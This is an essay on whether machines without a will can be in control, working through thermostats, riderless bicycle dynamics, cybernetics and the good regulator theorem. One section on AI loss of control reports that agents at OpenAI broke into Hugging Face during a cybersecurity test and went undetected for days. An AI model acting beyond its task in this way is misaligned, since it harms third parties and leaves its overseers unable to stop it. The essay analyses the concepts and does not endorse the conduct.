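# Can a machine without a will be in control?

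## What it means to ask whether a machine is in control

In engineering, control means bringing a measurable quantity, such as temperature or speed, to a chosen value and keeping it there. The word has broader uses outside engineering. When we say that people control their tempers, that a pilot has lost control of an aircraft, or that a party is in control of a parliament, we have in mind somebody who wants something. Many machines control things in the engineer's sense, but hardly anyone thinks a thermostat wants anything. This raises the question of whether a machine without a will can be in control and, if it can, of what.

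Our intuitions about whether a machine is in control vary across four examples. A bicycle pushed off fast enough can roll upright without a rider and recover from a knock. A thermostat keeps a room near the temperature set on its dial. An autoscaler is a program that adds copies of a web service when traffic rises and removes them when it falls, usually with no engineer watching. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through tools such as a web browser, and reads the result. It may do this for hours. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, describes such agents as systems that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals".

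The bicycle has no part dedicated to keeping it upright. The thermostat has a part that regulates the temperature, but a person chose the target temperature. It's harder to say who chose what with the agent, because a person sets the task and the program works out most of the steps.

### The vocabulary of a heated house

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, works through the usual teaching example, a furnace with a thermostat. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The room is colder than 65°F, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. When the temperature climbs slightly past 65°F, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace comes on again, and the cycle repeats through the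 day.

Most of the terms needed are already in that story:

- The *controller* is the part of a system that selects actions so as to bring some variable to a value or keep it there. Here it is the switching logic in the thermostat.
- The *controlled process* is what the controller acts on, here the furnace and the house. Engineers call it the plant.
- The *controlled variable* is the measurable quantity that the controller holds near a value despite other influences, here the room temperature. That value is the *reference value*, or set point: 65°F.
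- A *disturbance* is any influence that would move the controlled variable away from its reference value. Heat leaks out through the walls, the wind gets up, a child leaves the door open.
- A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a sensor picks up the result of an action and that result shapes the next action.

If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the furnace from six to eight every morning, the furnace is under *open-loop control*. The timer selects actions, perhaps sensible ones, but nothing senses their result. It runs the furnace for the same two hours whatever the weather, so the house overheats on mild days and stays cold on bitter ones.

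None of these terms refers to wanting. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, also defines control without referring to wanting, as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. The terms don't specify where the reference value comes from, which matters a lot.

To ask whether a machine is in control, we have to specify what it controls. The textbook chapter describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while somebody freezes in the study. The thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor, not throughout the house. The chapter also retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under the cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The employee had wants, intentions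 and, if anybody has it, free will, yet he was controlling only the reading, and nothing was controlling the batch. So whether or not control requires a will, having one doesn't guarantee control of the thing that matters.

### Under control, controlling, in control

Some of the confusion comes from three similar-sounding English phrases. "X is under control" means that X is within acceptable bounds and looks likely to stay there. "X controls Y" means that X acts on Y. "X is in control" means that X is the one running things, though speakers often leave out what X is in control of.

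Any of the three can hold without the other two. For example, a campfire in a ring of stones on wet sand is under control even after the campers have gone to sleep. But nothing is adjusting the fire, so nothing controls it, and nobody there is in control of anything. Some readers may want to reserve "under control" for cases where a controller is at work, and say that the fire merely has nowhere to go. That is a reasonable use of the words, though stricter than the ordinary one, and it implies that a bicycle that stays up with no controller on board isn't under control either.

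Another example is the thermostat in a house whose furnace is too small. On the coldest night of the year, the burner runs without a break and the temperature still sinks to 58°F. The thermostat still controls the temperature, because it is the part that acts on it, but the temperature is not under control. Few people would call the thermostat "in control" either, since the occupant chose the 65°F setting and can take the device off the wall.

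A party with a solid majority in parliament during runaway inflation illustrates the third phrase. The party is in control, although it doesn't control prices and prices are not under control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that political parties and school teachers can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions presuppose. They are also wary of the form "someone controls something" because they think it hides who set the goal and how that goal comes about. They define being in control as an ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which rules out the thermostat, since a person chose its range.

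One can heed the warning whether or not one accepts that definition. "The autoscaler controls the number of servers" is a claim about what acts on what. It does not follow that the autoscaler is in control without a further premise about goals or about who can overrule whom.

### What "will" can mean

"Will" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, having a will means having wants, as a hungry dog wants food. Even this sense is open to dispute, because people disagree about whether wanting involves feeling something. Chin and colleagues use "desires" functionally. In their usage, a corporation can want to maximise shareholder value without being conscious, and an AI system can have desires too if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

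*Forming intentions* means committing to do things. People often form intentions that conflict with what they want, as when someone on a diet wants cake but has decided not to eat it.

Having a will of one's own can also mean *choosing one's own goals*, as well as the steps toward them. A conscript has wants and forms intentions all day, such as to dig a trench or clean a rifle, but those intentions serve a war that other people chose. In this sense, he has little will of his own while on duty.

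The most demanding sense is *free will*, which is roughly being the source of one's choices in the way that makes praise and blame appropriate. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can have it if earlier causes fix everything that people do. If being in control of an aircraft required free will, nobody could say whether a pilot was in control until that dispute was settled. People may assume free will when they talk about control, but an accident investigator finds out whether the pilot had control by examining the rudder and what the pilot did with it, without considering determinism.

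### What "control" can mean

Four senses of "control" need separate names, and one heated house has room for all of them.

*Regulation* is keeping a variable near its reference value against disturbances. This is the engineering sense, and it is what the thermostat does.

*Guidance* is an agent's control over its own actions while it performs them. The occupant gets up in the dark to change the temperature setting, brushes against a table in the hall, and corrects her step. She is guiding her walk, regardless of what happens to the temperature.

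*Goal-setting* is choosing and revising the goals that one's actions serve. Someone chooses a goal when she decides that 65°F is warm enough, and revises it when she gets the gas bill and decides on 62°F.

*Authority* is the standing and practical ability to start, stop, redirect or override a process. Suppose a tenant's lease allows her landlord to lock the heating dial or turn off the boiler. He has authority over the heating even if he never touches it. Military usage is similar. Chin and colleagues quote a definition of control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do. Authority requires both standing and ability. A landlord who is abroad and out of reach lacks authority because he has no means of turning off the boiler, even though he has the right to. A burglar in the basement could turn it off, but he also lacks authority because he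 has no right to do so.

The distinctions between these senses aren't always sharp. The textbook chapter notes that newer thermostats use motion detectors and learn from a household's habits what temperature to aim for, so the 65°F target comes from the device itself. Whether this counts as setting a goal is debatable, because people still supplied the purpose of keeping whoever is at home comfortable.

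"Will" and "in control" each have four senses, so "Can a machine without a will be in control?" is sixteen questions, and they don't have one answer. A few are easy. Regulation doesn't require free will, since a thermostat regulates temperature without it. Goal-setting requires choosing one's own goals, because that is more or less what the word means. Others are hard, such as whether something can guide its actions without forming intentions, whether regulation already involves wanting in some thin functional sense, and whether authority must ultimately rest with somebody who can choose goals.

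Much of the disagreement about machines may come from people answering different questions out of the sixteen. Suppose two engineers are arguing about an autoscaler. One thinks it is in control because it got the service through a traffic spike while the team slept. The other thinks it isn't, because it works to a target that the team set and could easily change. Both are right, since the first means regulation and the second means goal-setting and authority. They would have to settle on one sense before they could really disagree.

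### Losing control

People use "control" just as loosely in the public debate about AI, where more is at stake. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that we lack reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems. According to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of making human control "a technical reality". Chin and colleagues complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often don't first establish what control is and what people stand to lose.

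Definitions of *loss of control* disagree. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns authority, mostly its practical half. The same paper quotes the International AI Safety Report, which describes a scenario where one or more AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and nobody can see how to regain it. As a definition, this is circular, because the reader must already know what control is.

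In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They borrow from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguished four types of control over AI according to how much interpretation people leave to the machine. The types range from literal obedience to orders (which fails on the order "Disobey me") to a system that acts unprompted on its estimate of what people would approve. All four concern human authority over a machine, so they don't correspond to regulation, guidance, goal-setting and authority. Uuk and colleagues also argue that people can't reliably control actions they can't predict. By that standard, nobody has much control over the moves of a strong chess program, although anyone can close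 the program.

Journalists often define loss of control more broadly. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. By this definition, an agent that opens one file outside its task has gone rogue, even if it stops as soon as its user objects and remains entirely under human authority. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and adds that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

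Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The rise may well be real and worrying, but the two figures alone don't show in how many of those incidents, if any, people lost the ability to shut something down.

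The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the best-known incident of the year. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July. Russell said that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" and that the agents "took control" of a large part of the company. The evidence for these two claims differs. The delay in detection is good evidence that OpenAI lost authority in the practical sense for a while, because it could not stop an intrusion it had not noticed. The delay is not evidence that the agents had set goals of their own; by OpenAI's account, their actions were a by-product of trying to solve the test. Chin and colleagues insist on separating the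 two claims, since people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. In one of their examples, judges lose some control over their proceedings because AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, though no machine has taken over those proceedings.

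## Why a riderless bicycle stays upright, and whether that is control

A riderless bicycle that recovers from a knock shows *self-stability*, the tendency of a system's own dynamics to return it to a particular state after a push, without a separate controller. Some engineers still describe the bicycle as a feedback system because of how it recovers.

### How a rolling bicycle recovers

If someone shoves the bicycle from the left, it starts to tip to the right, and gravity pulls it further over. As the frame leans, the front wheel also turns right, so the bicycle curves to the right and its tyres move back under the falling mass. People balance a broomstick on a palm in the same way, by moving the hand toward the side where the stick is falling. Once the wheels are back underneath, the frame comes upright, the handlebars swing back to the middle, and after a few shrinking wobbles the bicycle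 rolls straight.

A bicycle's spinning wheels help keep it upright through their effect on the steering. When a spinning front wheel tips to the right, a gyroscopic torque also turns it to the right. Many people think the spin holds the bicycle up directly, as it does a top, but *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011) points out that a moving bicycle with locked steering falls over exactly as a stationary one does.

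The other familiar cause of this self-steering is *trail*, the distance between the point where the front tyre touches the ground and the point ahead of it where the steering axis, if extended, would meet the ground. Modern bicycles typically have 2 to 10 centimetres of trail. When the bicycle leans, the ground's upward push on the tyre, acting behind the steering axis, turns the wheel toward the lean.

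### The linear model

Engineers and mathematicians have been writing equations for the bicycle since the 1890s, often with mistakes. Meijaard, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Linearized dynamics equations for the balance and steer of a bicycle*, derived them afresh and checked them against two computer simulations. Their model, which goes back to the Cambridge undergraduate Francis Whipple, has four rigid parts: two wheels, a rear frame, and a front assembly made up of the fork and handlebars. For small angles, the equation of motion is

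M q̈ + v C₁ q̇ + (g K₀ + v² K₂) q = f

Here q stands for two angles, the lean of the frame and the turn of the handlebars. A single dot means how fast the angles are changing, and two dots mean how fast those rates are changing. M, C₁, K₀ and K₂ are two-by-two tables of numbers that depend on the bicycle's shape and on where its mass sits. The terms are as follows:

- M q̈ is inertia, the resistance of the frame and front assembly to being sped up or slowed down as they lean and steer.
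- v C₁ q̇ is proportional to the forward speed v. It contains the gyroscopic torques from the wheels and the inertial reactions that arise as steering swings the bicycle onto a new path. In many machines this part of the equation would represent friction, but the model has no friction that uses up energy.
- g K₀ q is the effect of gravity, which pulls a leaning bicycle further over and also turns its handlebars.
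- v² K₂ q contains centrifugal and further gyroscopic effects, which grow with the square of the speed. Through this term, a turned front wheel pushes the frame upright.
- f is any outside torque, such as a gust of wind on the frame or a hand on the handlebars. After the shove it is zero.

The v² explains why slow bicycles are hard to balance. Based on the numbers Meijaard and colleagues give for their benchmark bicycle, just offsetting gravity takes about 0.4 degrees of steering for each degree of lean at 5 metres a second, and nearly 3 degrees at 2 metres a second.

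Whether the bicycle recovers depends on the solutions in which lean and steer grow or shrink exponentially. These have four growth rates, and the bicycle is self-stable only if all four are negative (strictly, if their real parts are). The benchmark bicycle is self-stable between about 4.3 and 6.0 metres a second, or roughly 15 to 22 kilometres an hour. At 5 metres a second, the side-to-side wobble halves about every 0.9 seconds. At 4 metres a second, it doubles about every 1.7 seconds until the bicycle falls. Above 6 metres a second, the wobble still dies away, but the bicycle slowly leans into a tightening spiral. This instability is mild, with the lean doubling only about every 7 seconds at 7 metres a second.

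These figures are for an imaginary bicycle that isn't quite riderless, since its 85-kilogram rear frame includes a rider sitting rigidly with hands off the bars. Other bicycles have other speed ranges. But when researchers measured the masses and dimensions of a real riderless bicycle, the rates predicted by the equations agreed well with those they observed.

Even without friction, the wobble dies out because its energy goes into forward speed. When Meijaard and colleagues simulated a sharp sideways disturbance at 4.6 metres a second, the bicycle ended up upright and about 2 centimetres a second faster.

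### A bicycle without gyroscopic effects or trail

For most of the twentieth century, people who had studied the question thought self-stability needed gyroscopic wheels, trail, or both. In 1910 the mathematician Felix Klein and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld published an analysis that seemed to show the gyroscopic effect was necessary. In 1970 D. E. H. Jones, who was trying to build an unrideable bicycle, cancelled the gyroscopic effect with a counter-rotating disk and found he could still ride with no hands, though barely. He could not do so after moving the front wheel's contact point ahead of the steering axis, and he concluded that trail was what mattered.

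Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle with neither a net gyroscopic effect from its wheels nor positive trail. It looks like a folding scooter, with small wheels and extra disks that spin backward to cancel the wheels' angular momentum. Its front tyre touches the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis, so its trail is slightly negative. They calculated that it would be self-stable above 2.3 metres a second. Then they pushed it off, let it coast, and hit the frame sideways. It recovered its balance and began to fall only after it had slowed to about 2 metres a second. The motion matched the calculation reasonably well, apart from some tyre slip when the frame was hit and a fast shimmy, which they attributed partly to looseness in the steering.

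The bicycle steers into a fall because of where its mass sits. The front assembly's mass is lower than the rear frame's and forward of the steering axis. The low front mass tends to fall faster than the high rear one, just as a short pencil balanced on its end falls faster than a tall broomstick. Since a hinge joins the two, the difference turns the handlebars toward the fall.

One working machine, however unusual, is enough to show that a bicycle needs neither gyroscopic wheels nor positive trail to be self-stable. The experiment did not show that these are unimportant on ordinary bicycles, and Kooijman and colleagues say that both often contribute. When they set the gyroscopic terms to zero for the benchmark bicycle, it was no longer self-stable. They also calculated that some designs with both gyroscopic wheels and positive trail are unstable at every speed, so the two together aren't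 sufficient either.

Every self-stable bicycle needs some coupling by which leaning causes steering, at least in the linear model. Neither research group could find a simple explanation beyond that. A suitably designed bicycle still recovers without gyroscopic effects or trail, which already makes it hard to find a controller in the bicycle.

### The case for calling it control

A bicycle that steers because it leans, and stops leaning because it steers, has a loop in it. Åström, Klein and Lennartsson (2005), in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, take the loop literally. They start with a simplified bicycle that has a vertical steering axis and no trail. Left alone, it falls over like an upside-down pendulum. It would stay up, at sufficient speed, if something steered it by the rule

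δ = −k₂ φ

where φ is the lean, δ is the steering angle and k₂ is a positive number. (They count leaning to the right and steering to the left as positive, so the minus sign means steering into the lean.) Engineers call a device that follows such a rule a proportional controller, because its correction is proportional to the error. A rider could apply the rule, and so could a motor.

Next they give the bicycle a realistic front fork, with a tilted axis and some trail, and work out how the forces on the fork turn it. The result is

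δ = k₁ T − k₂ φ

where T is the torque that somebody applies to the handlebars. With nobody's hands on the handlebars, T is zero, and what remains is the proportional rule. The fork's geometry does what the controller would have done. Åström and colleagues accordingly describe the front fork as negative feedback from lean to steering, and the bicycle as a feedback system.

The derivation treats the fork as if it responded instantly, and the model has acknowledged severe deficiencies. With the benchmark bicycle's wheelbase and steering angle, the formula predicts that self-stability starts at about 1.8 metres a second, less than half the 4.3 of the fuller model. But in the fuller model, too, lean affects steering and steering affects lean, so the case for a feedback loop still holds. Kooijman and colleagues are more guarded, and write that a self-stable bicycle is perhaps "something like a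 system with control, albeit self-imposed".

### The case against

The bicycle has no separate sensor and no power source for its corrections. The fork responds to a lean only because the lean twists it, and the energy comes from the bicycle's own weight and motion. These facts are an objection to calling this control, but I doubt they do much to settle the question.

Engineers call the float valve in a toilet cistern a controller, even though the water is its only power source and the same float both senses the water level and moves the valve.

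Unlike the bicycle, the float valve has a reference value that can be reset. Bending the float's arm changes the level to which the cistern fills. The bicycle returns to upright because of gravity and its own left-right symmetry, and no part of it holds a target lean that somebody could change.

The handlebar torque T isn't a reference value, though a defender of the fork might call it one because a constant torque changes the state in which the bicycle settles. In a simulation by Kooijman and colleagues, a small, steady leftward torque of 0.13 newton-metres put the benchmark bicycle into a steady turn to the right. But a steady breeze also moves the spot where a ball comes to rest in a bowl, and the breeze is just one more force acting on the ball.

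The bicycle also doesn't return to its old heading. It may have been rolling north before the shove and roll north-east afterwards. Meijaard and colleagues show that the forces and energies in the model don't depend on the heading, so nothing turns the bicycle back to north. This is a good reason to deny that the bicycle controls its course, but a weaker reason to deny that it controls its lean, since every controller leaves most things unregulated, as a thermostat does with humidity.

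### Balls, bottle caps and optimizing systems

The ball in a bowl is a harder test for the feedback view. If the ball is pushed to the right, the slope pushes it left with a force roughly proportional to the displacement. This could be written as a proportional rule and drawn as a loop from position to force. But if such a diagram were enough for control, control would be everywhere, and the bowl would control the ball, which hardly anybody would accept.

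But the ball sits at the lowest point available to it, while a typical bicycle rolling upright is at a peak, because any small lean or turn of the handlebars lowers its centre of mass. Unlike the bowl, which has no moving parts, the bicycle stays up only because one part moves in response to another, and it falls if you lock the steering.

We can infer little from an object's good effects, as a bottle cap shows. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan looks for a way to tell whether a piece of code performs optimisation, which roughly means searching for or pushing toward high values of some quantity. Under one kind of definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap meets this definition because far more water stays in the bottle with the cap on than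 without it, yet the cap is just a rigid object. Filan's liver would also count as optimising his bank balance, since he would earn very little without it.

The definition also excludes some genuine optimisers, as Filan argues in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A heating system with an automatic backup shows the same problem for control. If someone removes the thermostat, the backup keeps the room just as warm, even though the thermostat was controlling the temperature until then.

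Filan thinks a better definition should refer to a system's internal workings. One reader of his post suggested three requirements: sensing the state of something, having at least two possible responses, and linking the sensed state to the response in a way that tends to increase some objective. The cap senses nothing, and its only response is to stay put. The bicycle comes closer to meeting these requirements, because its front wheel can turn either way and the direction depends on the lean. Whether it meets them all depends on whether a twist in the fork counts as sensing.

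Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations. The definition doesn't require "some engine or agent or mind performing optimization" separate from the thing being optimized. The capped bottle seems to fail this definition, since spilled water doesn't return to the bottle. The riderless bicycle seems to meet it while moving at the right speed. Its target is upright rolling, and its starting points are the leans and wobbles from which it recovers.

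The ball in the bowl also meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempted definitions count such cases, and treats them as a boring kind of optimization. Flint can reasonably accept this, because he wants to describe the tendency of a whole system. But we can't use his definition to tell whether the system contains a controller, since a bicycle can meet it without having one.

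### Adding a rider or a motor

Åström and colleagues model a simple rider as a proportional controller who applies a handlebar torque in proportion to the lean. Their equation adds the rider's contribution to the fork's. If the fork supplies 0.3 degrees of steering for each degree of lean and the rider adds 0.2, the bicycle would recover in much the same way as a riderless one whose fork supplies the full 0.5. Somebody watching a recording of the two could have trouble telling the recoveries apart.

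A rider's control has detectable effects. Åström and colleagues cite a study of motorcycles that put the delay in a rider's steering response at about a tenth of a second. Riders also hold a course and stay upright at speeds at which the bicycle alone would fall. On a self-stable bicycle at a suitable speed, however, the rider may have little balancing to do. Skilled riders grip the handlebars lightly so that the fork can steer itself, while children who grip them stiffly interfere with that steering.

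A rider doesn't guarantee control either. The US Department of Transportation once commissioned a motorcycle that steered with its rear wheel, hoping it would be safer, but nobody could ride it.

If a tilt sensor, a small computer and a steering motor replace the rider, the motion may again look the same, but the source of the correction is now easy to find. The sensor measures the lean, the program compares it with a target, and the motor turns the handlebars using energy from a battery. Changing the target to 5 degrees makes the bicycle circle, and switching off the motor shows whether it falls without the correction. The computer doesn't need to want anything for this to work, but this bicycle has a controller in a sense in which the plain riderless bicycle arguably doesn't.

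Whether a riderless bicycle's stability counts as control depends partly on where one draws the boundary between controller and controlled process. Åström and colleagues in effect draw it between the front assembly and the rear frame, which makes the front assembly a controller acting on the frame. If the boundary is drawn around the whole bicycle instead, there is only a self-stable process, though both descriptions can fit the same motion.

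The boundary is only partly a matter of taste, though. Removing the motor's computer leaves a complete bicycle, but removing the fork doesn't, because the fork also holds the front wheel on. The fork also isn't the only thing that stabilises the bicycle. Kooijman and colleagues found that they could make almost any self-stable bicycle unstable by misadjusting any one of the trail, the front wheel's gyroscopic effect or the position of the front assembly's mass, and that all the design parameters interact. It therefore seems better to say that the riderless bicycle is self-stable and has no controller. An engineer can still call the fork a controller without getting the mechanics wrong, but not on the grounds that the bicycle recovers from a push, because the ball in the bowl recovers too.

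## Control as feedback toward a set value

Unlike a riderless bicycle, a thermostat has a sensor, a target that somebody can change, and a switch that serves only to correct the temperature. Many engineers, and the mid-century feedback theorists who called their field cybernetics, took devices like this as the model for control in general. They held that control needs no will, because no part of the feedback loop wants anything.

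### The loop in a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat set to 65°F turns the furnace on at 64°F and off at 66°F. It is 30°F outside, and the house loses 1°F an hour for every 10°F it is warmer than the outside air. The furnace adds 8°F an hour while it runs.

An old-fashioned thermostat senses temperature with a metal strip that bends as it cools. The dial sets how far the strip must bend to close an electrical contact, so the device compares the room's temperature with the reference value without doing any arithmetic. When the room cools to 64°F, the contact closes and the gas valve opens, which is the action. The furnace then warms the room by about 4.5°F an hour. After 27 minutes the room reaches 66°F, the strip has straightened enough to break the contact, and the furnace stops. The room cools for about 34 minutes, and the cycle starts again.

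If the temperature outside falls to 10°F, the furnace runs for 48 minutes at a time and rests for 22. It now runs 69 percent of the time instead of 44, and this large change in action keeps the controlled variable, the room temperature, between 64°F and 66°F as before.

In an online discussion of what control is, the commenter Richard Kennaway defined it as "what control systems do," which is to hold some measurable property at or near a reference value in spite of other influences that would change it. He listed five things that must be present, all of which a thermostat has: a variable, a means of sensing it, a reference value, a range of actions that influence the variable, and a rule that picks actions tending to close the gap between the variable and the reference value.

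The definition excludes many things that merely have effects. Ice that freezes in a crack may split a rock, but Kennaway denies that it controls the rock. Slate workers who let water freeze in their slabs do control the thickness of their tiles, because they do whatever it takes to get it right. An avalanche can destroy a village in its path, but it doesn't change course to hit a village it would otherwise miss.

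Kennaway's list doesn't include a will, but nothing on it rules one out. A thermostat meets the definition, and so does a driver who keeps a car in its lane. One objection, from the post he was answering, is that the definition leaves open where a mind's reference values come from. That is a fair objection to a theory of minds, but a weaker one to a definition of regulation, which only has to specify when something is holding a variable in place.

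### From torpedoes to perceptions

People built feedback devices long before they had a theory of them. *The Things We Do* describes how the ancient inventor Ktesibios kept the water in his clock at a constant level, much as a toilet cistern does. The claim that such devices explain purpose is much more recent. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

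The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set out the theory with Wiener and Bigelow in a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The essay classifies behaviour by how an object's effects on its surroundings relate to the surroundings' effects on it, leaving its inner structure aside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock is orderly but has no final condition to move toward. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can equally well be fired at random. By contrast, the essay calls a torpedo that seeks its target intrinsically purposeful.

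The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, which means that its distance from its goal determines what it does next, in a way that reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the old word "teleology" for purpose controlled in this way. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. With negative feedback, the torpedo's present error causes its next movement, so no future event has to.

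Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same account fitted people. When we lift a glass of water, we choose the goal and the muscle contractions follow. Patients with a damaged cerebellum can sit still, but when they try to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in the same way. The likeness is good evidence that bodies and machines can correct errors by similar means, but it isn't evidence that the machine wants to hit the light. They don't need such evidence, since their definition mentions only behaviour.

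The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby applied the idea to survival. In his account, an animal regulates its own essential variables, such as body temperature, and dies if they leave their limits. William Powers, whose papers are collected in *Living Control Systems* (1989), went further and argued that all behaviour is the control of perception. A control system holds the signal from its own sensor steady, as the employee at the nitroglycerin factory showed when he put the thermometer under the cold tap.

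Powers's view explains why feedback is easy to miss. Someone who could see only the weather and the gas meter would notice that the burner runs more on cold days, and might conclude that the thermostat simply responds to cold weather. The room temperature, which the burner keeps near the set value, would barely show up in the data because it barely moves. Kennaway defends a version of the theory in which many such loops make up the mind and body, with the output of a higher loop setting the reference value of a lower one. He grants that the lower levels are ordinary physiology and the upper ones are more speculative.

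### Two senses of control, and a little meaning

The cyberneticist Cliff Joslyn noticed that people use the word "control" in both a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, one thing controls another if its actions restrict what the other can do (Joslyn 1995, *Semantic Control Systems*). A valley or a bowl controls a ball in this sense, so this definition is too loose to distinguish controllers from other things.

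The narrow sense of control comes from control theory. A variable is under control if it stays the same despite changes that would normally move it. A ball in a valley would meet this standard only if it stayed at some point on the valley wall while the valley changed shape or gravity grew stronger. A spinning top holds itself up, but its axis moves if somebody tilts the table. A pot boils at a steady rate until somebody changes the heat. Joslyn says that both are stable and active, but neither has control in the narrow sense.

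He also rules out two cases that might seem to meet the definition. A ball bolted to a pedestal has no movement to restrain, and if a variable is cut off from its disturbances, there is nothing to counteract. By the same reasoning, a perfectly insulated room would keep its temperature without anything regulating it.

Joslyn also claims that control in the narrow sense requires meaning. He imagines a creature in the sea where warm water lies over cold. The creature can be too hot, too cold or just right, and it can swim up, swim down or do nothing. There are 3³ = 27 possible rules for matching an action to each state. Only three work. They all send the creature down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, and they differ only in what it does when it is just right. Picking out those three takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17, bits of information.

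The laws of physics don't determine which action a control system takes in response to which reading. A thermostat wired backwards, so that a warm room keeps the burner on, obeys the same physics as one wired correctly. Joslyn compares the link between reading and action to the link between a word and what it stands for, because it could have been different and something had to select it. To a creature that moves down when it gets too hot, "too hot" means "go down". He insists that this requires no consciousness or intelligence.

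"Meaning" may be too grand a word for this. A bicycle designer also selects the fork's geometry from many that would let the bicycle fall, and few of us would say that a lean to the right *means* "steer right" to the fork. The fork's response follows from physical law once it is built, but so does the thermostat's. We can still make the more modest claim that control requires the right match between states and actions, and that something must have selected this match. Joslyn holds that this something always involves life. Natural selection did it for the sea creature and engineers did it for the thermostat, so the thermostat's goals are really its designers' goals. If he is right, somebody's wants are part of every thermostat's history, although not part of its feedback loop. The sea creature lacks even that history, because natural selection has no wants.

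### Having enough responses

The right rule is of little use to a controller with too few actions. Ashby stated this limit as the law of *requisite variety*: a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that it must counter. The limit applies whether or not the regulator has a will. For a house, a crude version looks like this:

| Disturbance | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
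|---|---|---|---|
| Cold snap | Right | Too cold | Far too cold |
| Mild day | Too hot | Right | Too cold |
| Heat wave | Far too hot | Too hot | Right |

With all three responses, a regulator can get the outcome "right" in every row. A house with a furnace but no air conditioning lacks the last column, so it will be too hot in a heat wave however good its thermostat is. When different disturbances lead to different outcomes within each column, as they do in this table, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With three disturbances and two responses, there are at least two outcomes, and only one of them can be "right".

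An ordinary thermostat can only turn the furnace on or off, but it can handle many different outdoor temperatures by varying how long the furnace runs. Running for 69 percent of an hour supplies more heat than running for 44 percent. In the earlier example, the thermostat has no stronger response left at −15°F, when the furnace can no longer hold 65°F even by running continuously.

Variety is necessary for regulation but doesn't guarantee it. The thermostat wired backwards has exactly as many responses as the good one.

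### Whether a regulator needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seemed to prove the claim in their title, and they concluded that the brain must learn by modelling its environment. If every controller had to contain a model of what it controls, it would be harder to maintain that control is possible without anything like a mind.

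The theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on the two. The regulator does well if the outcome varies little. The measure of variation is entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that on mild days the best possible regulator sometimes heats the house and sometimes does nothing, so that the house is sometimes too hot and sometimes right. We could then make it choose more often the action whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But the best regulator already gives the lowest possible entropy, so it can't mix outcomes in this way. In any given state, all the actions it uses must lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the rest.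 The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state, which we can write as R = h(S) for some function h.

In the theorem, "model" means only that function. In the table above, it has three entries: heat in a cold snap, do nothing on a mild day, and cool in a heat wave. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but that these will be unnecessarily complex.

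John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agents, thinks the title of the original good regulator paper is badly misleading. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. The theorem shows how the best regulators behave, but not what they contain.

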